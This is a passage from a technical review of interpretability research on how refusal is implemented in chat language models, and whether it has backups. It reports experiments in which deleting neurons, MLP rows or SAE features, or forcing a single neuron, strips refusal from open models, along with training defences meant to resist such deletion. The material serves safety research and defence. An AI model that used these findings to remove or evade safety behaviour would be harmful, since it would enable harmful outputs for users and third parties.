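The last two are attribution methods, which trace an output back to the rows that produced it. Relevance propagation divides the output score among the rows, layer by layer. Integrated gradients increases the input in steps from zero to its full value and adds up how sensitive the output is to each row along the way.

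The two most stable rankings were among the worst, since deleting the rows they ranked last badly damaged the model. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons they selected overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs. Their selection is therefore repeatable, but the copying experiment is better evidence that the neurons matter.

### Installing refusal by deleting rows

Eswar and colleagues then used the attribution methods to make models refuse more. They looked for rows that favoured complying more strongly on harmful requests than on matching harmless ones, and set the top-ranked rows to zero. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B refused harmful requests before and after the rows were zeroed. The last column compares the top 1% of rows in the two rankings.

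| Kind of request | Before | After, relevance propagation | After, integrated gradients | Overlap of the two top 1% sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 65% | 96% | 91% | 4.9% |
| Crime | 36% | 97% | 91% | 4.6% |
| Adult content | 9% | 88% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Medical | 4% | 67% | 66% | 3.2% |
| Legal | 1% | 50% | 55% | 3.0% |

Overlap here is the number of rows that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. It was 3% to 6% in all four models tested, compared with about 0.5% for random sets. Two sets of equal size with 5% overlap share about 9.5% of their rows.

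The effect depended on which rows were deleted. Deleting the rows chosen by relevance propagation led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse 81% of hate requests, while deleting the same number of random rows in each layer led it to refuse 27%. For medical requests, the figures were 77% and 0.3%.

The deletions also had side effects. In the same model, the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. After the medical and legal edits that used relevance propagation, which removed 10% of the rows, the model could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems in the test.

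### Do many working sets mean many copies?

Eswar and colleagues conclude that "refusal lives in a redundant subspace", where many different sets of rows are sufficient. The deleted rows promoted compliance, so deleting them removes opposition to refusal but adds no new source of it. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a trained model holds many copies of refusal, so that one can take over if another is lost.

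Suppose a model has a single refusal signal that contributes +5 and eight units that each contribute −1. The margin is their sum, −3, so the model complies. Deleting any four of the eight units raises the margin to +1, and the model refuses. There are 70 such sets of four, some of which share no units with each other. Yet the model has only one source of refusal. Without that signal, deleting all eight opposing units would raise the margin only to zero.

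The low overlap may also exaggerate how different the two selections are. In these models, an MLP neuron computes

activation = f(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are two separate rows and f(0) = 0. Deleting either row silences the neuron. If one method chose g and the other chose u for every neuron, the overlap would be zero although the two deletions had exactly the same effect. Rows of these two types made up 69% of the top 1% chosen by relevance propagation in Qwen3-8B and 78% in Llama-3.1-8B. Besides, Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap at 1%, while the edits that worked deleted between 0.5% and 15% of the rows.

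Another editing experiment shows that a set of units' ability to produce refusal can mean little. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ranked MLP output units by their importance for refusal and trained only the highest-ranked ones to make models refuse more. As a control, they trained only the lowest-ranked units in the same way.

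| Model and request | Before | Highest-ranked units trained | Lowest-ranked units trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 35% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual content | 8% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 42% | 84% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 4% | 43% | 19% |

The ranking helped, especially in Llama, but the lowest-ranked units could also produce a good deal of refusal. The training probably added this ability to them rather than drawing on a spare copy they already held. The comparison with Eswar and colleagues is loose, because deleting rows cannot add anything new, but in both cases the edited model shows what can be made to produce refusal, not what produced it before.

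Eswar and colleagues say they did not test whether any set is necessary. They could test this by using each method to select rows that favour refusing, then running a double knockout on the two sets.

### Overlap between kinds of harm

Eswar and colleagues also compared the rows selected for different kinds of harm. In Qwen3-8B, the top 1% of rows selected by relevance propagation overlapped by 44.5% between hate and crime, and by 28.7% between medical and legal requests. The overlap between kinds from different pairs was at most 13%, still far above chance. Llama-3.1-8B had the same two clusters, but they were less distinct.

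These figures cast further doubt on the many-copies reading. The rows that one method selected for hate and for crime overlapped by 44.5%, while the rows that different methods selected for the same topic overlapped by only about 5%. The low overlap between methods therefore probably reflects how they rank rows more than how many copies of refusal the model has.

Kasliwal and colleagues found more overlap between kinds of harm, from 54% to 61% in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that refusal mostly uses one shared network. But their sets contained the top 20% of units. For two random sets that each contain a share p of all units, the expected overlap is

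p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance is 11% for sets of 20% and 0.5% for sets of 1%. The average overlap of 57% that Kasliwal and colleagues found is therefore about five times the chance level, and the 44.5% overlap for hate and crime is almost 90 times the chance level.

The two groups also scored importance differently. Kasliwal and colleagues compared a harmful request followed by refusing words with the same request followed by complying words, which favours units that handle the wording of a refusal on any topic. Eswar and colleagues subtracted each row's importance on harmless requests, which should leave more of what is specific to a topic. Both results could be correct if a model uses partly different units to recognize different harms but the same units to word its refusals.

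The choice of harmful requests can also change which neurons are selected. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) selected safety neurons in four models with ten different datasets. Of the neurons selected with at least one dataset, 48% to 62% were selected with all ten. That is fairly high, since a neuron missing from even one set doesn't count. But the figure fell to between 14% and 19% when the researchers excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests. Deleting neurons selected with one dataset may therefore leave others that matter for different requests, and the remaining refusals could look like the work of a backup mechanism.

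### Deleting a neuron or forcing it to oppose

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, tested seven chat models and found that intervening on one neuron was enough to get past refusal. If the intervention only deleted the neuron, this would show that the neuron has no adequate backup. But an intervention can also force a neuron far past zero, against its usual sign, so that it pushes towards complying, and getting past refusal that way would not show that a backup is missing.

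In Muller's terms, the first change is a loss of function and the second is an antimorph, which works against the normal function. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, a dose of −1 sets a neuron to the value it would have on a matching harmless request. Forced opposition goes well beyond that.

Suppose a neuron normally adds 10 to a baseline margin of −4. In one model, nothing can replace the neuron. In another, a backup adds 10 whenever the neuron stops supporting refusal.

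| Model | Intact | Neuron deleted | Neuron forced to −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | +6, refuses | −4, complies | −24, complies |
| Full backup | +6, refuses | +6, refuses | −14, complies |

The backup in the second model works perfectly, but the forced neuron overrides it. Both models comply in the last column, so only deleting the neuron, not forcing it, can show which model has a backup.

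Normalization further strengthens the effect of forcing a neuron to a value that opposes refusal. A very large value lengthens the residual stream vector, so normalization shrinks every other contribution. If the vector doubles in length, a backup component that would have added 10 adds only 5.

In the plain deletion, researchers would set the neuron to a neutral value, such as its average on harmless requests, and record the refusal margin. Suppose the neuron normally contributes 10 to that margin. If the margin falls by 10 to below zero, nothing makes up for the loss. If it falls by 10 but stays above zero, the other contributors are enough to keep it there without adjusting. If it falls by clearly less than 10, something compensates for the loss.

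### What deleting neurons has shown

The available deletion experiments removed sets of neurons and mostly counted refusals. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) set a selected 0.1% of MLP neurons to zero in eight chat models and tested the models on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals before deletion | Refusals after deletion |
|---|---|---|
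| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the model that kept refusing after each of Kwon's single-head removals. The fall from 93% to 12% supports the suspicion that its MLP layers produce much of its refusal behavior.

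In Qwen2.5-7B, the rest of the model could not compensate for the deleted set, although neurons within the set might still back one another up. Qwen2.5-3B still refused more than half of the requests after the deletion. This could be because the model has backups, because other neurons also contribute to refusal, or because the refusal margin was large to begin with.

The percentages are approximate. In another set of runs, the intact Llama-3.2-1B refused 43% of harmful requests instead of 90%. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the examples they used to select neurons, but those examples cannot affect a model with no neurons deleted.

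Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to searching for backups in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, which studied ten models that accept both images and text. They set one candidate neuron at a time to its average on harmless requests and kept those that lowered the probability of a refusal significantly more than control neurons did. Then they held all of these at their averages and searched again, for up to three rounds. The table shows five of the models and their refusals of openly harmful requests.

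| Model | Neurons found in round 1 | Neurons found later | Refusals, intact | Refusals without all these neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 14 | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 29 | 85% | 13% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60 | 22 | 88% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 59 | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 33 | 98% | 90% |

Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the neurons. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe those found later as backups that the dominant neurons had masked. Some may be, but each round tested only a limited number of candidates from the top of a list, so a neuron could have entered the second round only because those above it had been removed. A backup must also have a larger effect after the first removal than before it, and the number of neurons found in each round does not measure that change.

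In some of the models, deleting the neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases, and the model often still refused using different words. The neurons in these models may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

One result does look like masking. When the researchers repeated the search with harmful images and a neutral question, no neuron in Gemma-4-31B passed the test, although the model usually refused. Yet deleting the 123 neurons they had found with text lowered its refusal rate on such image requests from 89% to 63%, so some of those neurons must contribute to refusing images. Each may contribute too little to stand out, others may compensate when one is deleted, or the initial screening may have excluded them before the deletion test.

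The neurons are already sorted into rounds, so knocking out the first-round neurons and the later ones together would be straightforward. The effect on the refusal margin would distinguish backups from further contributors that the first round missed.

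## Features that become active only after others are removed

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct evidence of backups than the neuron searches did. It examines features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the type of network that Joad and colleagues used to compare kinds of refusal. In two chat models, it found features that were inactive while the model processed a harmful request, but that often had to be removed along with the active ones before the model would comply.

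### How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation

An SAE's encoder takes an activation from the residual stream, computes a score for each of many thousands of features, and sets low scores to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's fixed direction and adds the results. Training pushes the SAE to reproduce the original activation with as few active features as possible. The SAEs that Prakash and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B have about 65,000 features per layer, of which roughly 40 to 80 are active on a typical token.

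If z₁ is the score of the first feature and d₁ its direction, an activation h can be written as

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

where e is the error, the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. To remove a feature, researchers subtract its term and leave the rest, including e, in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs into a model in the same way.

Suppose an SAE has a weapons feature with a score of 4 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and a chemistry feature with a score of 2 and direction (1, 0). Multiplying each direction by its score and adding the results gives (4.4, 3.2). If the actual activation is (4.5, 3.0), the error is (0.1, −0.2). Subtracting the weapons feature's contribution from the actual activation leaves (2.1, −0.2), which still includes the error. If the experimenter dropped the error as well, the result would be (2, 0), and any later change in the model could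 come from removing what the SAE had missed.

An SAE's reconstruction error can be large. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variation in activations unexplained, even after excluding the one direction that dominates the total. Any part of the refusal signal that lies in this error remains even when every SAE feature is removed.

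Projecting out the refusal direction at every layer erases anything a backup component writes along it, whereas removing only some features leaves others that can still become active. Removing a feature whose activation is zero changes nothing, because there is nothing to subtract.

### Silent features that keep refusal going

For each harmful prompt, Prakash and colleagues searched for a small set of features that made the model comply when removed together. They started with features with directions close to the refusal direction, whether or not they were active, and discarded those that made little difference. Most of the remaining features had a score of zero on the prompts for which the search had selected them.

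They then repeated the removal without the silent features. The table shows how many of the 861 prompts led to answers that a classifier judged harmful.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the critical sets | 110 | 2,538 |
| Silent features among them | 77 (70%) | 1,656 (65%) |
| Harmful answers, intact model | 71 | 4 |
| Harmful answers, active features removed | 372 | 103 |
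| Harmful answers, active and silent features removed | about 603 | about 284 |

The paper gives the last row as rates of 0.70 and 0.33, and the figures for the intact models as 71 and 4. The 71 and 4 must be counts, since a rate of 71% in the intact Llama model would mean that removing the features had no effect.

Removing the full sets therefore produced about 532 additional harmful answers in Llama and 280 in Gemma. Of these, 231 in Llama (43%) and 181 in Gemma (65%) depended on also removing the silent features.

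A threshold on the refusal margin cannot explain this result by itself. A threshold can mask a small contribution, but a feature that stays at zero contributes nothing, so some of the silent features must have become active after others were removed. Setting the silent features to zero kept them at their original value. This resembles the experiment in which Gong and colleagues froze GPT-2's backup heads to block their response.

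It is less certain that the removal activated the features. Prakash and colleagues checked that the features were inactive on the prompt, but a feature can be inactive there and active while the model writes its answer. Their follow-up analysis suggests that some were. They describe removing only the inactive features and discarding the prompts on which this made no difference. If those features had been inactive on every token, removing them would never have made a difference, and the researchers would have discarded every prompt. Either the description is inaccurate or some of these features were active during the answer in the intact model.

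The number of silent features may also overstate how many matter. Prakash and colleagues tested features in small random groups and kept or discarded each group as a whole, so an irrelevant feature could be kept because others in its group mattered. They reduced this problem by repeating the search and keeping only the features selected every time.

### Llama's first token

Prakash and colleagues also recorded on which tokens the silent features became active after the removal. In Llama, 74% became active on the fixed tokens that surround the user's request, and about 97% of these were active on the first token, which marks the start of the text.

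The first token is a strange place for a backup to refusal. Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the first token's activation is the same whatever the user asks, and a feature there cannot detect a harmful request. If such a feature becomes active after another is removed, it is responding to the removal.

The first token can still affect the answer, because all later positions can attend to it. Many attention heads direct much of their attention there when no other position is more relevant, and models support this with very large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% when they excluded the first position.

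SAEs describe these large values poorly. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Llama used 62 features to reproduce them, and these features were active almost only on the first token. When Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, only 3% of those features reappeared.

Removing a feature can push an activation outside its normal range. Suppose two features contribute (3, 1) and (3, −1), which add up to (6, 0). Removing the first leaves (3, −1), where the second component no longer cancels to zero. In four other models, this loss of cancellation accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the most influential features.

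Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs, so their results may not apply to the ones Prakash and colleagues used. But removing the features clearly impaired Llama, whose average prediction loss on a general collection of texts rose from 2.46 to 3.35, making it about 2.4 times as uncertain about the next token. Removing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. In Gemma, removing the features raised the loss only from 3.40 to 3.55.

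Gemma's silent features also became active on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of their activity on the first token. When Prakash and colleagues activated the silent features during harmless requests, Gemma called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it, while Llama produced broken sentences that repeated the word "no". The evidence for masking is therefore stronger in Gemma. In Llama, the silent features may mostly reflect damage to the first token.

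Llama's response may depend on how the experimenter removed the features, just as faulty RNA, rather than the missing protein, triggers transcriptional adaptation. To test this, the experimenter could set the active features to their usual values on harmless requests instead of to zero. If the inactive features then stayed inactive, their earlier activity was a response to the zeroing.

### A dormant feature or a different description?

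Even without damage, a feature can become active when no backup has switched on, because the SAE's cut-off can make a gradual response look sudden. Suppose the encoder's score for a feature is 3 − 0.5s, where s is the signal from other features, and the SAE sets scores below 2 to zero. In the intact model, s is 4, so the score is 1 and the feature appears silent. Removing the signal raises the score to 3, and the feature appears active. If the signal falls by only a quarter, the score rises to 1.5 and the feature still appears silent.

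Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of standing response in counterweights, but through the SAE it looks like a dormant spare. Weakening the active features in steps and recording the scores before the cut-off would distinguish the two. The feature offsets part of the loss in either case, so finding a standing response would refute the claim that the feature had been dormant but not the masking interpretation.

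Small changes to the input often move features across the cut-off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to simple descriptions, such as changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". This typically silenced 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun. Of the silenced features that had also been active in earlier layers, about 80% now had scores close to zero on the noun, which suggests that few were strongly suppressed. Some silent features would therefore probably become active after almost any intervention. Prakash and colleagues do not report how many do so after a random one.

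Alternatively, the SAE may split one concept across several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a general feature can stay inactive when a more specific one covers the same case. A request about a bomb might activate a "bomb" feature while a broader "weapons" feature stays at zero. If an experimenter removes the "bomb" feature in one layer, part of the signal remains and may activate the "weapons" feature of a later layer's SAE. Removing both features would then do more damage than removing one, even though the model had only one signal and no backup.

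Splitting probably doesn't fully explain why features appear and disappear, since Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in SAEs designed to reduce it. But Prakash and colleagues used only one set of SAEs per model, and they acknowledge that SAEs trained from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. Repeating the experiment with other SAEs would show whether the silent features are part of the model or an artifact of the particular SAEs used.

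### The controls

The experiments on GPT-2's name movers are a useful standard for judging this evidence.

| Control | GPT-2's backup heads | Silent refusal features |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the responding parts at their original values | Yes | Yes |
| Hold random parts at their original values instead | Yes | No |
| Remove a different set of primary parts | Yes, matched for damage | Random active features, matched only in number |
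| Measure a graded margin | Yes | No, only counts of harmful answers |
| Weaken the primary parts in steps | Yes | No |

Removing random active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma. The Llama figure presumably excludes the 71 prompts that the intact model already answered. This control shows that the critical sets as a whole differ from random sets of active features, but it provides little evidence about the initially inactive features in them.

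The most useful missing control would remove the active critical features while holding an equal number of other silent features at zero. If harmful answers still rose to 603 in Llama, the chosen silent features would have no special connection to refusal. Gong and colleagues found that freezing random heads in GPT-2 lowered the margin almost half as much as freezing the known backups, so this kind of control can make a considerable difference.

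### Other active features can also finish the job

Prakash and colleagues then looked for other features to remove instead of the silent ones. They used a factorization machine, a statistical model that considers both single features and pairs that occur together. When they removed the features it selected as well as the active critical features, the number of harmful answers rose from 372 to about 491 in Llama and from 103 to about 267 in Gemma.

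This recovers about half of the difference that the silent features made in Llama and nine tenths of it in Gemma. Much of the refusal that survived the first removal could therefore have come from features that were active all along, each too weak to matter alone. That would still be masking, but it wouldn't require any feature to become active after the removal.

Prakash and colleagues found that removing only the added features broke Llama's refusal on 330 of 372 prompts. It also turned off 12% of the active original critical features on average and reduced the activity of the others by 81%. The two sets look more like steps in a chain than backups for each other, because the model would have kept refusing if the original features could replace the added ones. In Gemma, removing only the added features broke refusal on just 8 prompts.

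Features chosen by a simpler model, which ignores pairs, broke refusal on only 101 prompts in Llama. Prakash and colleagues conclude that refusal features interact nonlinearly. But the factorization machine was trained to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and its training data didn't include the results of removing features. It finds pairs of features that are informative together, which is different from epistasis. The comparison also favoured the factorization machine, because the researchers chose its features for their similarity to the known critical ones.

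### Harm features upstream of refusal features

A chain also appears in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which studied the same two models. The researchers excluded the first token because its activations are abnormally large and it comes before any harmful content. They listed the features that most affected refusal for each of seven kinds of harm, such as fraud and physical violence. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists, and the researchers call these refusal features. They call the others harm features, since these tended to respond to particular harmful words.

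To test whether harm features drive refusal features, Yeo and colleagues reversed the sign of the harm features' activity and increased its magnitude. They compared the result with that of the same intervention on 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Model | Fall in refusal features' activity, harm features reversed | Same, random features reversed | Fall in probability of "I", harm features reversed | Same, random features reversed |
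|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The word "I" matters because it begins many refusals, such as "I cannot help with that." The harm features clearly influence the refusal features, but as with the neurons forced to oppose refusal, the table probably overstates the effect of simply removing them. About half of the refusal features' activity still remained, so they also receive input from elsewhere.

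In a separate test, Yeo and colleagues reversed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. Llama then mostly kept refusing, so its harm features seem to act mainly through the refusal features. In Gemma, the harm features had more effect by themselves. In both models, reversing the refusal features ended refusal more often than reversing the harm features did.

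Disguised requests provide evidence without altering the model. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests reworded to look innocent with plain versions that the models refused. When the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% less active. The harm features weakened less than the refusal features in the successful cases, by 49% in Gemma and 10% in Llama. Llama could apparently still detect much of the harm in a disguised request even when its refusal features were much less active.

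### Two feature sets for two kinds of refusal

Feature removal can also test whether different kinds of refusal depend on the same parts of a model. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Gemma-2-9B normally declines both. For each kind of request, they selected 250 middle-layer features that were more active on those requests than on ordinary questions. They then removed one set at a time and counted refusals by their phrasing.

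| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

This is a double dissociation, since each removal impairs one function and largely spares the other. A single dissociation would be weaker evidence because, as with tool calls, one signal with two thresholds could produce it. A shared signal could not produce both results, because weakening it always ends the more fragile kind of refusal first. The two sets must therefore carry at least partly different signals.

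The samples had only about 20 requests of each kind, so the fall from 100% to 95% represents a single response. Khindkar and Povarova describe encoding and decoding the activation with the SAE but do not mention keeping the reconstruction error. But removing random features in the same way left refusals unchanged, so the SAE's errors alone do not explain the losses.

The separation was weaker in the model's late layers. Removing harm features from one of these layers made the model more compliant with both kinds of request, although the effect on questions about the model was uncertain. The two kinds of refusal may share some components in these layers, perhaps for wording the answer.

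The experiment provides less evidence about backups. The model still refused more than half of the harmful requests after the harm features were removed, but those refusals could have come from other features, from the SAE's error or from later layers that restored the signal.

### When a deflection counts as a refusal

The size of the losses depends on how researchers score the answers. Khindkar and Povarova also had a language model sort the answers into formal refusals, deflections and answers that were neither. A deflection avoids the request without openly declining it, for example by changing the subject.

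| Request and condition | Refusals by phrasing | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, intact model | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, harm features removed | 55% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| About the model, intact model | 100% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| About the model, self-reference features removed | 35% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Removing the self-reference features eliminated almost two thirds of the model's refusals to answer questions about itself, when refusals were identified by their phrasing. But the model still refused or deflected 90% of these questions. Most of the formal refusals that disappeared had become deflections.

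A third score measured compliance on a scale from 0 to 5. Removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the self-reference features raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55), so there may have been no effect. By this score, the experiment establishes only half of the double dissociation.

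Khindkar and Povarova also changed the wording of refusals without stopping the model from refusing. They added the direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones while Gemma responded to ten questions about itself. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. Gemma still declined most of the questions, but now it often said that answering could hurt someone.

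In some models, a feature that seems essential to refusal may mainly control how the answer begins. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down the refusal direction of a small model into features related to the style of a refusal. Only one of them accounted for the direction's causal effect, and it did so by producing the opening word, such as "As". An experimenter who removed this feature and counted stock phrases like "As an AI" could record a complete loss of refusal, even if the model still declined in other words.

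## Training models to keep refusing after parts are removed

In most models tested so far, removing enough of the right neurons, directions or features stops the model from refusing. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by training models to refuse while some of their parts are switched off. Some wanted to protect open models, whose users can delete components, and others wanted models to resist disguised harmful requests. Their results are also useful for studying redundancy, because if training can add a backup, comparing a model before and after training may reveal what the original lacked.

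### Switching off the leading neurons

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, trained three chat models to refuse without the neurons that best separate harmful from harmless requests. The training repeats three steps:

1. In each layer, a linear classifier learns to tell harmful from harmless requests, and the neurons that count most towards "harmful" form the leading set.
2. The model trains on harmful requests with the leading set switched off.
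3. After 200 training steps, new classifiers select a new leading set.

A neuron that is switched off cannot contribute to the refusal, so training has to change other parts of the model. If other neurons take over, the next classifiers should select those neurons, and the model then has to refuse without them too.

The safety loss, which training tries to minimize, has three terms. Let p be the output probabilities of the intact model on a harmful request, and q the probabilities with the leading set switched off. The loss is

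L = −log p(refusal) − log q(refusal) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is small when the intact model refuses, and the second is small when the impaired model refuses. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the intact model refuses with probability 0.9 and the impaired model with probability 0.2. The first two terms are then 0.11 and 1.61, and the third is 1.36 if all other answers count as one outcome. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from the impaired model's failure to refuse.

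The models also learned an ordinary task, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews. When the weight updates from the safety loss and the task conflicted, Gao and colleagues removed the conflicting part of one of them, chosen at random. They then deleted safety neurons with an existing method, NeuroStrike, and had a second model judge the answers to harmful requests. The table shows results for models trained on the sentiment task.

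| Model | Harmful answers after deletion, no defence | Same, SafeNeuron | Same, NeuronGuard | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% | 92% | 89% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% | 94% | 93% |

SafeNeuron, an earlier method by Zhaoxin Wang and colleagues (2026), was the strongest of six defences used for comparison. The best of the other five still allowed harmful answers 42% to 57% of the time. Across four tasks, NeuronGuard lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the largest loss was in Qwen on school mathematics.

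Gao and colleagues also designed two deletion tests to attack their own method. In the first, they deleted the leading neurons of the Llama model, then searched again and deleted the next set, for five rounds. Afterwards, 9% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 83% without the defence. In the second, they searched for neurons with a nonlinear classifier, which could find combinations that linear ones miss. This time, 5% of answers were harmful with the defence and 75% without it.

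These figures count harmful answers, so a model that produces nonsense after a deletion would score as safe. Gao and colleagues do not report how coherent the answers were.

### Does switching off the neurons make the difference?

Extra refusal training might protect a model even if no neurons are switched off. Gao and colleagues tested this in the Llama model by leaving out parts of their method. With only the first loss term, 71% of the model's answers were still harmful after deletion. The figure was 78% when they added the second term without the third, so requiring the impaired model to refuse did not help by itself. With the full method, it was 4%.

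The third term rewards the model if switching off the leading set changes nothing. The model could achieve this by developing a backup that takes over, or by moving refusal out of the leading set altogether. Refusal does seem to move during training. When the researchers selected the neurons only once, with SafeNeuron's method, 29% of answers were harmful after deletion. Reselecting them every 800 steps lowered this to 26%, every 200 steps to 4%, and every 50 steps to 1%.

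Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, also trained models to refuse with selected neurons switched off, while keeping their answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. They ran a more informative control, training the same models with either no neurons or an equal number of random neurons switched off. After training, they used a different method to find the leading neurons again and deleted those. The table shows the number of harmful answers to 313 requests.

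| Model | Before training | Nothing switched off | Random neurons switched off | Leading neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |

Refusal training alone helped somewhat, especially in the Llama model, but most of the protection came from switching off the leading neurons in particular.

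Another of their controls omitted the term that preserves harmless answers. Deletion then produced at most 4 harmful answers, but the models used refusal phrases on 27 to 73 of 100 school mathematics problems. A low count of harmful answers therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has a backup, since a model that refuses almost everything may start with a refusal margin high enough to keep refusing after a deletion.

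Ying and colleagues also deleted increasing numbers of neurons from a protected Llama-3.2-1B. With 2% deleted, all its answers were still valid text, and 11 were harmful, compared with 2 after random deletions, so some neurons still mattered more than others. With 10% deleted, 16 answers counted as harmful, but a second judge found no valid text in any of the 313 answers, so we can't tell from the low count whether the model was still refusing.

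### Freezing neurons and dropping heads at random

SafeNeuron is also meant to make other neurons learn to refuse, but it freezes the neurons that contribute most to refusal instead of switching them off. Their weights stay fixed during preference optimization, so any improvement has to come from the rest of the model. However, the frozen neurons still contribute to refusal, and if they already make the model refuse, the others have little left to learn.

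Ying and colleagues collected results for several training methods. The table gives the average number of harmful answers after deletion, again out of 313, for nine models.

| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 256 |
| Tuning the leading neurons (SN-Tune) | 234 |
| Preference optimization, nothing frozen | 147 |
| Preference optimization, leading neurons frozen (SafeNeuron) | 90 |
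| Refusal training, leading neurons switched off (Mask2Shield) | 14 |

The results in the three middle rows come from the SafeNeuron paper itself, and the methods used different training data, so small differences mean little. Still, preference optimization with nothing frozen accounts for about two thirds of SafeNeuron's improvement. It accounts for almost all of the improvement in Llama-3.2-3B, where the counts were 20 with freezing and 22 without, and in Gemma-7B, where both were 23. Ordinary training can evidently make a model keep refusing after a deletion that previously stopped it from refusing.

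Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, applied dropout to attention heads in four chat models. While the models trained on refusals of harmful requests, each head had a 50% chance of being switched off. All heads stayed on for harmless requests. The researchers then removed up to 200 heads, starting with those that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. As they removed more heads, harmful answers increased much more slowly than they had before the training.

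This suggests that more heads now support refusal, but part of the gain could come from the additional refusal training. Huang and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same examples without dropout. The random control in Mask2Shield does not rule this out, because it switched off only a few thousand neurons, a far smaller disturbance than losing half of the heads.

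### Concentrating refusal instead

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained only neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They grouped neurons with similar activity and trained one shared update per group. Across ten text models, the success rate of disguised harmful requests fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. Retraining all the weights lowered it to 1.0% but changed 7.6 billion parameters on average, compared with 0.4 million for NeST.

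NeST should increase the refusal margin without adding a backup. Suppose the selected neurons add 10 to a baseline of −4, giving a margin of +6. Training them to add 20 raises the margin to +16, but deleting them still leaves it at −4. Behrouzi and colleagues did not test this because they designed NeST for hosted models, whose users cannot access the neurons. The closest evidence, though weak, comes from SN-Tune, which also trains the neurons that contribute most to refusal. It left models almost as vulnerable to deletion as before, but it also hardly improved refusal in the intact models.

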